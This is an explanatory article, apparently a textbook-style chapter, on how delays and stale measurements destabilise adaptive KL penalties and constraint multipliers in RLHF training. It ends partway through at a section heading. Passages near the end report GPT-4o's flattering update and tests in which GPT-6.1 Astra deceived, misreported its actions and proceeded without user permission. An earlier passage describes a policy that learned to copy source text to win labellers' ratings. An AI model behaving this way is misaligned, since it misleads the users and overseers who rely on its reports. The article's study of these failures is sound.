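# Delayed and stale safety signals in feedback-controlled AI training

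## How does a training run adjust its own safety penalty?

In feedback-controlled training, software measures an AI model during the training run and adjusts a penalty in response. The penalty discourages behaviour that the main training signal would otherwise encourage. One common penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting version, and another grows as the model breaks a rule more often. The developer sets a target, such as a permitted amount of drift, and a few lines of code raise the penalty's weight when the measurement is above the target and lower it when the measurement is below. This takes time, so the model has already changed by the time a measurement affects the penalty.

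### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Many of these penalties come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT and later chat assistants. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, splits it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its outputs and use them to train a reward model, which scores any output by how much people would probably like it. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

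The policy is the model being trained, which gives each possible output a probability. The reference policy is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one that the last step started from. Each change the optimiser makes to the policy is a policy update, and a run contains many. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports an early application of the method at OpenAI, in which the policy produced two million outputs per run in batches of 512 or 1,024. That makes roughly 2,000 to 4,000 rounds of sampling and updating.

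A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score hard enough can find outputs that score well and read badly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a penalised reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the output, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference policy gives it, and the penalty coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is about 0.69β when the policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to give an output. When the policy is less likely to give it, the penalty is negative and adds to the reward. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied, coherent and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.

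### Measuring drift

The average of that log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one polite and one blunt. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. After some training the policy gives the polite answer 90%. Then

KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

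Two identical policies have a KL of zero. A shift from 50:50 to 60:40 gives 0.02 nats, and a shift from 50:50 to 99:1 gives 0.64. Practitioners often speak of "KL distance", although Lambert points out that KL does not meet the formal requirements for a distance.

A real language model has too many possible outputs to sum over, so the training code averages the log ratio over a batch of sampled answers. This makes the estimate noisy. In the example, a polite answer contributes +0.59 and a blunt one −1.61, so the average of a few samples can easily be far from the exact value of 0.368.

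The coefficient β determines how far the policy will eventually move. Lambert shows that under the best policy for the penalised reward, each output's probability is its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the polite answer scores 1 and the blunt one 0. With β at 2, the policy ends up polite 62% of the time, at a KL of 0.03. Lowering β to 1 raises these figures to 73% and 0.11, and lowering it to 0.5 raises them to 88% and 0.33. The policy needs many updates to reach these end points.

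In a real run, nobody can work out beforehand which β will produce a given KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished with quite different KLs, so in some experiments they set a target KL and let β vary to reach it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) also does this, with a target KL of 0.15, because it compares models of different sizes, up to 405 billion parameters, and a fixed β gives them different amounts of drift.

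Lambert describes the KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large reasoning runs that did well without one. According to the same paper, the penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a flawed reward model but does not correct the flaw.

### Putting a price on violations

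Controlling drift is indirect, but sometimes the developer can instead define the harm and count it. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots to reach a goal across a floor with hazards on it. Each contact with a hazard added to a running cost, and the task was to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d.

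The standard way to handle such a constraint is to fold it into the objective:

reward − λ · (cost − d)

The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier. After each measurement, the code adds a small multiple of (cost − d) to λ and never lets λ fall below zero. So λ rises while the policy's cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation".

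The same textbook gives the example of a drone that relays network traffic. It can fly to a crowded spot and transmit at high power, which earns 5.2 in reward but adds 1.4 in delays for users, or hover where it is, which earns 2.8 in reward and adds 0.2 in delays. With the penalty weight λ at 4, flying scores 5.2 − 5.6 = −0.4 and hovering scores 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0, so hovering wins. With λ at 1, flying wins by 3.8 to 2.6. The two actions tie when λ is 2, so if λ has to climb from 1 to 4, training keeps favouring flying until λ passes 2, even if the violations are already clear.

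### The loop they share

Stooke and colleagues observed that constrained training has the form of a feedback loop, like a thermostat or a car's cruise control. An adaptive KL penalty has the same form, as does a person adjusting the water temperature in a shower.

| Part of the loop | Shower | Adaptive KL penalty | Constrained cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | a comfortable temperature | a chosen KL | the cost limit d |
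| Measurement | the water on the skin | log ratio averaged over a batch | average cost over recent trials |
| Error | too hot or too cold, and by how much | measured KL minus target | measured cost minus d |
| Controller | the bather | the rule that changes β | the rule that changes λ |
| What the controller sets | the tap | β | λ |
| What responds | the water | the policy | the policy |

The policy in the bottom row responds slowly. A new value of β or λ changes the reward on the next batch, but each update shifts the policy only a little, so drift or cost changes over many updates. This lag would remain even if the controller's readings were perfect and instant.

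A shower illustrates what happens when the readings are also late. In *The shower equation*, Budd (2021) describes a bather who finds the water too cold and turns up the hot tap. Nothing changes at first because the hot water is still in the pipe, so the bather turns the tap further. Then all the heat arrives at once, and the bather turns the tap down, again waits too briefly, and ends up cold. Michiels, in *Delays effects in dynamical systems and networks*, treats this "hot shower problem" as an oversimplified model that still has most of the interesting behaviour of delayed control.

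A bather can adjust the hot tap in three ways, each of which has a name in control engineering. Proportional control responds to the present error, so the colder the water is, the further the bather opens the tap. Integral control responds to the accumulated error, so the bather keeps opening the tap for as long as the water stays cold. The tap's position then depends on how cold the water has been and for how long. Derivative control responds to the error's rate of change, so if the water is warming fast, the bather eases off while it is still cool. PID control adds the three responses together. Each has a gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error of a given size.

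The ordinary rule for λ is pure integral control, which only adds up past violations. Stooke and colleagues kept the integral term because without it a small violation can persist indefinitely. They added a proportional term to respond faster and a derivative term to act before the cost reaches the limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same scheme, with minor changes, to control β.

### Four kinds of lag

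The water in the pipe is a pure delay, meaning that every reading arrives intact but a fixed number of updates late. The controller may then correct an error that no longer exists. In an example from the textbook *Control Theory Tutorial*, a system that approaches its target smoothly without a delay does so with shrinking oscillations when the delay is small, and becomes unstable when the delay is larger.

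Infrequent measurement is a different problem. Someone who measures the temperature of a bath once a minute gets an accurate reading each time, but then relies on it for a minute while it goes out of date. A training run has the same problem if it doesn't check for rule-breaking at every update.

Averaging also causes lag, which developers deliberately accept because single readings are noisy. *Pixelis* (2026), a project on models that reason about images, applies a moving average with a factor of 0.9 to its KL reading before passing it to the controller. If each update keeps 0.9 of the old average and adds 0.1 of the new reading, the weighted mean age of the readings is nine updates. Ten updates after a sudden jump in KL, the average reflects about 65% of the jump.

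The last kind of lag is in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues noted that a reward model fitted to the reference policy's outputs has to score unfamiliar text once the policy has moved away. So they kept collecting human judgements of the current policy's outputs during the run and retrained the reward model 19 more times. This mattered for summarisation but made little difference on simpler style tasks. Periodic retraining is also a feedback loop, but a slow one that corrects the policy by replacing the reward model instead of changing β or λ. Between updates, the reward model scores every answer immediately, but the scores may be wrong because it learned its standards from an older policy's answers.

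Pure delay, infrequent measurement and averaging all make a correct value arrive late, and averaging also blurs it. An outdated judge can
 give a wrong value even when there is no lag, so it helps to distinguish delay from staleness. Delay is the number of policy updates between an event in training and the controller's reaction to its measurement. Staleness is the number of policy updates between the current policy and the one that produced some data or on which developers fitted a judge.

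Suppose the policy writes a batch of answers at update 1,000, and the controller acts on their KL at update 1,008. The delay of eight updates makes the answers eight updates stale, but they still accurately reflect the policy at update 1,000. Now suppose a reward model fitted at update 1,000 scores a fresh answer at update 1,500. The score has no delay, but the reward model is 500 updates stale, and waiting longer would not make the score more accurate. A run can have both problems, for instance when a stale reward model scores the answers and the controller gets the scores late.

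Practitioners already blame lag for some failures. In a troubleshooting table for constrained training, Bista attributes a cost that swings up and down to multiplier updates that are "too aggressive or lagged", and violations that persist while reward improves to a penalty that is too weak or a multiplier that is delayed. The table gives no threshold for how much lag is too much. Developers need to know when a late or stale signal will make a penalty overshoot its target, oscillate around it, or tighten only after the policy has done what the penalty was meant to prevent.

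## Where do the delays come from, and how long are they?

The harm a lag does depends partly on its length. In AI training, lags range from a few seconds to several days, depending on whether the controller is waiting for a calculation, another computer or a person. The shortest lags occur while the training code processes a single batch of answers.

### Using one batch several times

A large model takes a long time to write a batch of answers, so training code commonly uses each batch for several policy updates. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over every batch and updated the policy once per pass. The policy wrote all the answers before the first pass, so by the fourth pass the answers were three updates stale. The delay in adjusting β was slightly longer, at four updates, because the code measured KL on one batch and used the new β on the next.

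Their runs contained roughly 8,000 to 16,000 updates, so a lag of three or four updates is small. They also used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the damage from lag. For each token (a word or part of a word), PPO divides its probability under the current policy by its probability when the answer was generated. If the probability has risen from 20% to 30%, this importance ratio is 1.5. PPO uses the ratio to weight what the policy learns from the answer, but for answers that scored well it caps the ratio, typically at about 1.2. Once the policy has moved that far, the batch no longer pushes it further in the same direction.

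### Writing and learning at the same time

In synchronous training, the trainer (the part of the system that updates the policy) waits until the model has written the whole batch of answers. Writing them takes up most of each training step, from 70% to over 90% in measurements cited in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026). Much of that time goes to waiting for a few slow answers, while processors that finished early sit idle. In one workload measured in *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), the median answer took 5 seconds and the slowest 1% took 86 seconds or more.

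Asynchronous training avoids the wait by running the two jobs in parallel on separate groups of processors. One group writes answers continuously, and the other updates the policy whenever it has enough of them. The answers become stale because the policy keeps changing while they are on their way to the trainer.

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, describe a system of this kind from Tsinghua University and Ant Group. An answer passes through it as follows:

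1. A controller sends a prompt to a generating machine, which starts writing with the latest version of the policy that it has.
2. If a newer version arrives before the answer is finished, the machine stops, loads the new version, reprocesses the text so far and carries on from there.
3. The finished answer goes to a scoring service, which might compare a maths result with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code.
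4. The answer and its score wait in a buffer until there are enough for a batch. The trainer takes older answers first and uses each one only once.
5. The trainer updates the policy and sends the new version to the generating machines.

A version is what the trainer sends out in the last step, and it may include one or more policy updates. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) sent out a new version after every update for an 8-billion-parameter model and after every fourth update for a 30-billion-parameter model. A staleness of two versions would therefore mean two updates in the first run and eight in the second.

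Li and colleagues split an answer's staleness into the part that builds up while the answer is being written and the part that builds up while it waits in the buffer. Suppose a machine writes half of an answer with version 10 and half with version 12, and the trainer uses the answer at version 15. When the machine finishes, the first half is two versions old and the second half is current, so the average staleness is one. The answer then waits in the buffer for three more versions, which raises the average to four.

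In their runs, the delay from waiting grew. When the generating machines produced answers faster than the trainer could use them, a backlog formed, and every update made each answer in the backlog one version older. The delay from writing answers stayed fairly steady, though it was larger for long answers. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, so a system that discards its oldest answers may end up training mostly on easy problems.

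### What happens to unfinished answers

Engineers disagree about how to handle an answer that is unfinished when a new version of the model arrives. AReaL finishes it with the new version, and several later systems do much the same. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes long answers that were each generated by several successive policies. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that updating the generating machines without pausing them made generation up to four times faster on the same hardware, with no loss of accuracy.

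Standard PPO assumes that a single policy generated the whole answer, so an answer generated by several successive policies doesn't fit the theory. But such an answer is also less stale, because its later parts come from newer policies. *PipelineRL* (2025) tested this by using saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to simulate both switching policies mid-answer and using one old policy throughout, at lags of up to 32 updates. Answers that switched midway stayed closer to the current policy, as measured by KL divergence, than answers generated entirely by the old one.

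*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and lets the old version of the model finish the answers it started. The Chinese company Meituan used this system to train a 560-billion-parameter model. Several versions run side by side, within a window of fixed size. The window moves forward only when every answer from the oldest version has reached the trainer, so no answer can fall further behind than the window allows, and the system never has to throw away a long one.

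### Staleness limits

Most of these systems set a maximum staleness. AReaL enforces its limit by holding back new requests. Before the controller sends out a prompt, it checks that

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + s

where N is the number of answers requested so far, B is the batch size, i is the current version, s is the limit, and the brackets mean rounding down. With batches of 1,000 answers, a limit of 4 and the policy at version 100, the controller can request answers up to number 105,000. It then has to wait for version 101. A limit of zero gives synchronous training.

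Fu and colleagues let answers lag by up to 8 training steps for maths and 4 for code. By their published figures, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 14.8 hours for 250 steps, or about three and a half minutes per step, so a maths answer could be nearly half an hour behind. The largest, with 32 billion, took 31.1 hours for 60 steps, or about half an hour per step, so a limit of 4 steps allowed a lag of about two hours.

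Other developers set stricter limits. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that discards any answer more than one update old, and *Li2SAO* (2026) also discards answers that exceed a set lag.

Fu and colleagues tested how much staleness matters by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with different limits on staleness. They compared ordinary PPO with a modified version. Ordinary PPO caps changes relative to the policy that generated the answer, which holds the current policy close to an outdated one. The modified version still accounts for which policy generated the answer, but caps changes relative to a more recent policy. With no staleness, the model scored 42.0% on AIME 2024, a set of school mathematics competition problems.

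| Maximum staleness (versions) | Ordinary PPO | Modified PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| no limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

The modified version lost little up to a limit of 8 and clearly more beyond it. Ordinary PPO already did poorly at 4. Oddly, it scored lower there than at 8 or 16, but Fu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance may account for some of the dip.

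Later experiments also found that large lags did damage, though the lag at which it appeared varied. Li and colleagues saw slower early learning as they raised the limit on lag, most clearly at 8. Within 300 steps, their 8-billion-parameter model reached an average of 41.1% on six maths benchmarks with synchronous training and 36.3% with asynchronous training. The asynchronous figure rose to 41.3% when they discarded surplus answers before these could go stale. Developers accept the risk because asynchronous training is faster. In a timing test on six processors, an update took 26 seconds, compared with 97 seconds for synchronous training.

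Larger lags can ruin a run. *GAC* (2026) reports that training collapsed at a lag of 32 under GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt and favours the better ones. Training stayed stable at the same lag with an added safeguard that monitors the direction of successive updates.

The number of updates is not the whole explanation, however. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the lag and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy. They sent a new version to the generating machines every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so the answers' staleness climbed from zero to 7, 15 or 31 and then reset. These are the results for two small Llama models:

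| Learning rate | New version every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | collapse at update 32 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 32 |
| 0.0000005 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 64 |
| 0.0000002 | stable | collapse at 160 | collapse at 160 |
| 0.0000001 | stable | stable | collapse at 320 |

Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the longest interval at which runs stayed stable. A lag of 16 updates can be harmless or cause collapse, depending on how far the policy moves in that time. Once a run was unstable, the time of collapse depended on the learning rate, not the interval. Some runs improved for a while before they collapsed, so a rising score did not prove that the lag was safe. Most settings had only one run, but three runs with different random seeds gave the same collapse times for the larger model at an interval of 32.

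These experiments measure how well a policy learns from old answers, not how well a controller sets a penalty from them, and Li and colleagues had switched the KL penalty off. A limit of 8 that is safe for learning may therefore not be safe for adjusting β. Modified PPO corrects the learning signal for the age of the answers, but if a controller averaged drift over the same batch, that average would still be out of date unless the code corrected it too.

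### Waiting for a score

A small reward model scores answers almost instantly, but other methods are slower. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) used a language model to mark answers against a list of criteria. Marking took about 60 seconds per training step, longer than writing the answers (40 seconds) or updating the policy (15 seconds). A smaller judge cut the marking time to 18 seconds and did only slightly worse. In *JURY-RL* (2026), formal proof checks added about 200 seconds to a maths training step that otherwise took 100 seconds. A judge model added 80 seconds in the same setting.

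For AI agents that write software, scoring accounts for a smaller share of the delay because the work takes so long. In *Dockerless* (2026), attempts at a coding task took an average of 2,308 seconds (about 38 minutes), and scoring added 41 to 180 seconds.

For a controller, the delay that matters is counted in updates, and slow scoring does not necessarily add any. If the trainer waits for the score before making the next update, the delay is zero, but the run takes longer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that scoring with a large judge model made each step 79.9% longer than scoring with fixed rules. Scoring some answers while others were still being generated reduced the overhead to 43.5%, and a faster judge reduced it to 7.7%.

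If the trainer does not wait for scores, the same scoring time can mean a delay of several updates or none. A score that takes three minutes would arrive about seven updates late at the 26 seconds per update that Li and colleagues measured. In the largest AReaL run, where a step took half an hour, the same score would arrive well before the next step.

Code tests sometimes hang, so developers limit how long they wait for them. *Code-A1* (2026) allows each test 10 seconds. If the testing software fails, the system waits a minute and tries again, up to five times, and then gives the answer a score of zero. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a time limit for each test based on the slowest correct answer so far, plus some slack. Code that exceeds the limit also scores zero. These rules keep the delay short but make the scores less accurate, since a correct but slow program can get the same score as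 a wrong one.

*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026), which proposes a way to use late scores, lists three signals that can arrive after the policy has been updated: code tests, panels of large judge models, and human review of difficult cases. It puts the lag at several updates for code tests and minutes for human review, but these figures describe deployed systems and are not measurements.

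The scoring standard can also be out of date. *AMARIS* (2026) concerns a written marking guide that software keeps revising during training. Pausing training for each revision made it take nearly twice as long as running the revisions in the background. On most benchmarks the results differed by no more than 0.2 points, so a slightly outdated guide did little harm in this case.

### Waiting for human labels

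Human judgements take longer still. Ziegler and colleagues collected theirs during the run by asking people to choose the best of four answers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) puts the usual time between generating a sample and getting its label back at about 30 minutes. That would be about 8 training steps at the pace of the smallest AReaL run, or nearly 70 at 26 seconds per update. Ziegler and colleagues limited the gap by pausing training whenever the labels fell too far behind.

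Checking the labels took much longer than collecting them. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labellers, mixed in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed, and it dropped people who did badly on them. But a person had to answer several questions before a pattern emerged, and by then some of their labels had already been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues write that drops in quality often became apparent only after a run had ended, sometimes well after.

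The test questions also went stale, because they came from the reference policy's outputs. They looked just like the real questions at the start of a run, but as the policy changed, labellers could in principle tell the two apart. A labeller could then answer the test questions carefully and rush the rest.

The task was also hard to check because good labellers often disagreed. When two of the paper's authors picked the best of four answers, they made the same choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A single odd choice was therefore weak evidence that a labeller was careless.

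Labellers could work fastest by checking whether a summary copied the original text, since copied sentences are usually accurate, and the policy learned to copy. In the finished policy's summaries of news articles, 98% of the sentences came straight from the source. Ziegler and colleagues had not wanted this. They say they failed to notice and penalise it because quality control is difficult during a live run.

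They concluded that faster labels were not worth the trouble. For later work they planned to collect labels in large batches, freeze the reward model while the policy trained, and then collect another batch. This gives people time to check the labels, but the reward model grows staler between batches.

### When people have to notice

When the training code doesn't measure a fault, the feedback loop closes only once a person notices the problem and intervenes. For example, a code change in the same OpenAI project accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy earned more for answers that people disliked. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote only that, whatever the prompt.

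The labellers' ratings clearly showed during the run that something was wrong. But the ratings went to the training code, which was using them backwards, so prompt and accurate labels only made matters worse. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished, when they could still fix the bug but not save the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. With one, a labeller who saw a stream of obscene answers could have halted the run.

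A fault of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in early May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released the update. No test in the release process measured flattery.

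OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, complaints and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Testers had raised doubts early enough to prevent the release, but users' reactions came two days after it, when OpenAI could only limit how long the new version stayed in use.

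With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI acted on the earlier signal. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model. The launch had been due in October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The decision followed alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that in these tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without the user's permission. The findings came early enough to stop the release, but after the training that had produced the behaviour, so they could change the training only of a later model.

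The table lists delays counted in updates first, then delays measured in time, and sorts each group from shortest to longest. Delays without a measured size come last. Conversions from versions to hours use the AReaL training times.

| Source of the delay | Size | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous training, strict limit | 1 update | *Motif 3* |
| Several passes over one batch | up to 3 updates | Ziegler and colleagues |
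| KL measured on one batch, β changed for the next | 4 updates | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Scoring by judge model or proof checker | 18 to 200 seconds per step; no updates if the trainer waits | *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, *JURY-RL* |
| Human labels | about 30 minutes | OpenAI |
| Asynchronous training, looser limit | about half an hour to two hours (4 to 8 versions) | Fu and colleagues |
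| Response to GPT-4o's flattery | about 2 days to the first fix, 4 to full withdrawal | OpenAI's account of May 2025 |
| Discovery of poor labelling | often after the run had ended | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Discovery of the reversed reward | after the run had ended | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | after training, before the planned launch | Ray, Gangwar |

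## Why does a late measurement cause overshoot and oscillation?

A late measurement does more harm when the controller reacts strongly, because it makes larger corrections before it sees their effect. The simplest loop that shows this has one equation:

x'(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

Here x(t) is the error at time t, for instance the measured drift minus the target, and x'(t) is its rate of change. The gain is k, and the delay is τ. Without a delay, the correction is proportional to the current error, so the error dies away smoothly at any gain. With a delay, the correction is proportional to the error τ earlier. *Control Theory Tutorial* explains that the system then moves towards its target too fast, because its speed still depends on the earlier, larger error.

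With time counted in policy updates, a gain of 0.1 means each update removes 10% of the reported error. An adaptive KL penalty is more complicated because β changes the policy only gradually, but even the simple loop can overshoot and oscillate.

### Gain times delay

The loop's behavior depends on kτ, the product of the gain and the delay. Suppose the error has been 1 for at least τ when the controller switches on. The readings stay at 1 for another τ, so the controller corrects at a constant rate and removes kτ of error before the readings change. With a gain of 0.1, that is 40% of the original error for a delay of 4 updates and 150% for a delay of 15. In the second case, the error passes the target and reaches −0.5 before the readings show any improvement.

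To find out when the error settles without oscillating, try a solution that decays smoothly, x(t) = e^(−st), where s is the speed of decay. Substituting it into the equation gives

−s · e^(−st) = −k · e^(−s(t−τ))

Dividing both sides by −e^(−st) leaves s = k · e^(sτ), which rearranges to

kτ = sτ · e^(−sτ)

The right-hand side rises from 0.30 when sτ is 0.5 to a maximum of 1/e (about 0.368) when sτ is 1, then falls to 0.27 when sτ is 2. If kτ is above 1/e, no value of s satisfies the equation, so the error can't decay smoothly and has to swing from one side of the target to the other.

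A similar substitution shows when the swings stop dying out. Try a swing of constant size, x(t) = sin(ωt), where ω is the frequency in radians per unit of time and a full cycle is 2π radians. The equation becomes

ω · cos(ωt) = −k · sin(ωt − ωτ)

If the delay is a quarter of a cycle, then ωτ = π/2 and the right-hand side becomes k · cos(ωt). The two sides match when ω = k, so swings of constant size occur when kτ = π/2, or about 1.571. Each cycle then lasts 2π/ω = 4τ.

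For swings that shrink or grow, put a factor e^(σt) in front of the sine. Matching the two sides then gives σ = −k · e^(−στ) · cos(ωτ). The cosine is positive while the delay is less than a quarter of a cycle, which makes σ negative, and the swings shrink. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) sets out the full range of behaviour:

| kτ | What happens to the error |
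|---|---|
| up to 0.368 | it dies away without crossing the target, if it was steady beforehand |
| between 0.368 and 1.571 | it crosses the target again and again, in shrinking swings |
| 1.571 | it can swing for ever at a constant size, with a period of 4τ |
| above 1.571 | it swings further and further |

The example from *Control Theory Tutorial* fits this because kτ is 1.25 at the smaller delay, where the swings shrink, and 1.65 at the larger delay, where they grow.

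With no delay, every correction pushes against the error. With a quarter-cycle delay, the strongest push comes just as the error passes through zero, and it drives the error further in the direction it was already moving. Over a full cycle, the controller pushes the right way half the time and the wrong way half the time, so the swings neither shrink nor grow. With a longer delay, it pushes the wrong way more than half the time.

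The 4τ rule dates back to at least 1942, when the engineers Ziegler and Nichols put the period at the edge of stability at four times the lag, in a passage Skogestad reproduces in *PID tuning using the SIMC rule*. The University of Pittsburgh's *Delay equations in biology* checks a case just past the edge, with a gain of 2 and a delay of 0.8. A simulation gave a period of 3.31, close to the 3.2 that the rule predicts. The rule can also be used to estimate the delay from the period. If a simple loop close to its limit swings once every 40 updates, its total delay is probably about ten updates.

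The same problem occurs in periodic breathing, in which a few deep breaths alternate with a few shallow ones. The brain adjusts breathing to the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, but with a delay. Bertram's *Delay-Differential Equations* describes a model of this loop and data from patients whose breathing cycle took about 1.2 minutes. For a cycle of that length, the delay in the model is 18 to 30 seconds, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the cycle. The delay can exceed a quarter of a cycle here because the carbon dioxide level also tends to return to normal without a delay.

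A low gain avoids the swings but makes the correction slow. In the simple loop, the error shrinks fastest in the long run when kτ is 1/e, and even then it takes a time τ to fall to 37% of its value. A higher gain reaches the target sooner but takes longer to settle. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about training with delayed gradients, which set the direction of an optimiser's updates. Without random noise, updating continuously from late gradients is no better than waiting for the result of each update before making the next. A controller can do better if it can work out the present error from old readings, as a Smith predictor does with a model of the system.

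### The same loop in steps

Training code works in separate updates, so the equation becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)

where d is the delay in whole updates. The edge of stability is again a swing of constant size, x(t) = sin(θt), where θ is the angle covered per update. The change from one update to the next is then 2 · sin(θ/2) · cos(θ(t + ½)), because the change falls halfway between the two. The correction, −k · sin(θ(t−d)), matches it when θ(d + ½) = π/2 and k = 2 · sin(θ/2). So the loop is stable when k is positive and below

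2 · sin( π / (2(2d + 1)) )

*At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2019) derives this limit in a study of asynchronous training. It also gives the approximation π/(2d+1), which is accurate for delays of one update or more. This equals the continuous limit π/(2τ) with τ = d + ½. The extra half is there because each correction applies for a whole update, so it is on average half an update old.

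Substituting x(t) = z^t, with z between 0 and 1, reduces the equation to k = z^d · (1 − z). The largest gain k at which the error can settle without oscillating occurs at z = d/(d+1).

| Delay d (updates) | Largest gain without oscillation | Stability limit | Period at the limit (updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 | 22 |
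| 10 | 0.035 | 0.149 | 42 |

Even with no delay, a gain above 1 causes overshoot because the controller corrects by more than the whole error in one update. A delay of one update halves the gain above which the loop becomes unstable, and cuts the largest gain that avoids oscillation to a quarter of its value with no delay.

Suppose d = 2, so the controller works from readings two updates old, and the error has been 1 for several updates when a controller with a gain of 0.5 starts work. The first two corrections each subtract half of the reported error of 1, which brings the error to 0.5 and then to zero. The third correction still uses a reading of 1, so it pushes the error down to −0.5. The fourth uses the reading of 0.5 and takes the error to −0.75. The fifth uses the reading of zero and changes nothing. The sixth is the first to push the error back up, four updates after it reached zero.

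The table shows the rest of this run and two others, one with a gain just low enough to avoid oscillation and one with a gain above the stability limit.

| Update | Error with k = 0.14 | Error with k = 0.5 | Error with k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.50 | −1.10 |
| 4 | 0.46 | −0.75 | −1.31 |
| 5 | 0.36 | −0.75 | −1.03 |
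| 6 | 0.28 | −0.50 | −0.26 |
| 7 | 0.21 | −0.13 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 1.10 |

With a gain of 0.5, the overshoot is 0.75, and each swing is about three-quarters as large as the one before. With a gain of 0.7, each swing is larger than the last. The cautious controller never overshoots, but almost half of the error remains after four updates. If the error were an excess of rule-breaking, the policy would keep breaking the rule throughout that time.

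Giladi and colleagues tested the limit on real networks. In their version, x is the distance between a network's weights and a good solution, and k is the learning rate multiplied by the steepness of the error surface around that solution. They trained an image classifier without delay until it settled, then introduced a delay and looked for the highest learning rate at which its weights stayed near the solution. As the formula implies, that learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the delay.

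They also trained networks from scratch with a delay of 32 updates. At the usual learning rate, one network got 10% of its answers right on a ten-category task, no better than guessing. When they reduced the learning rate in proportion to the delay, it got 88.6%, compared with 90.4% for equivalent training without a delay. On a larger task, training failed to converge when they reduced the rate by only the square root of the delay. These tests involved the learning process itself, not a penalty controller, but they show that a formula from a one-line equation can be a useful guide to networks with millions of weights.

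### Phase lag and the delay margin

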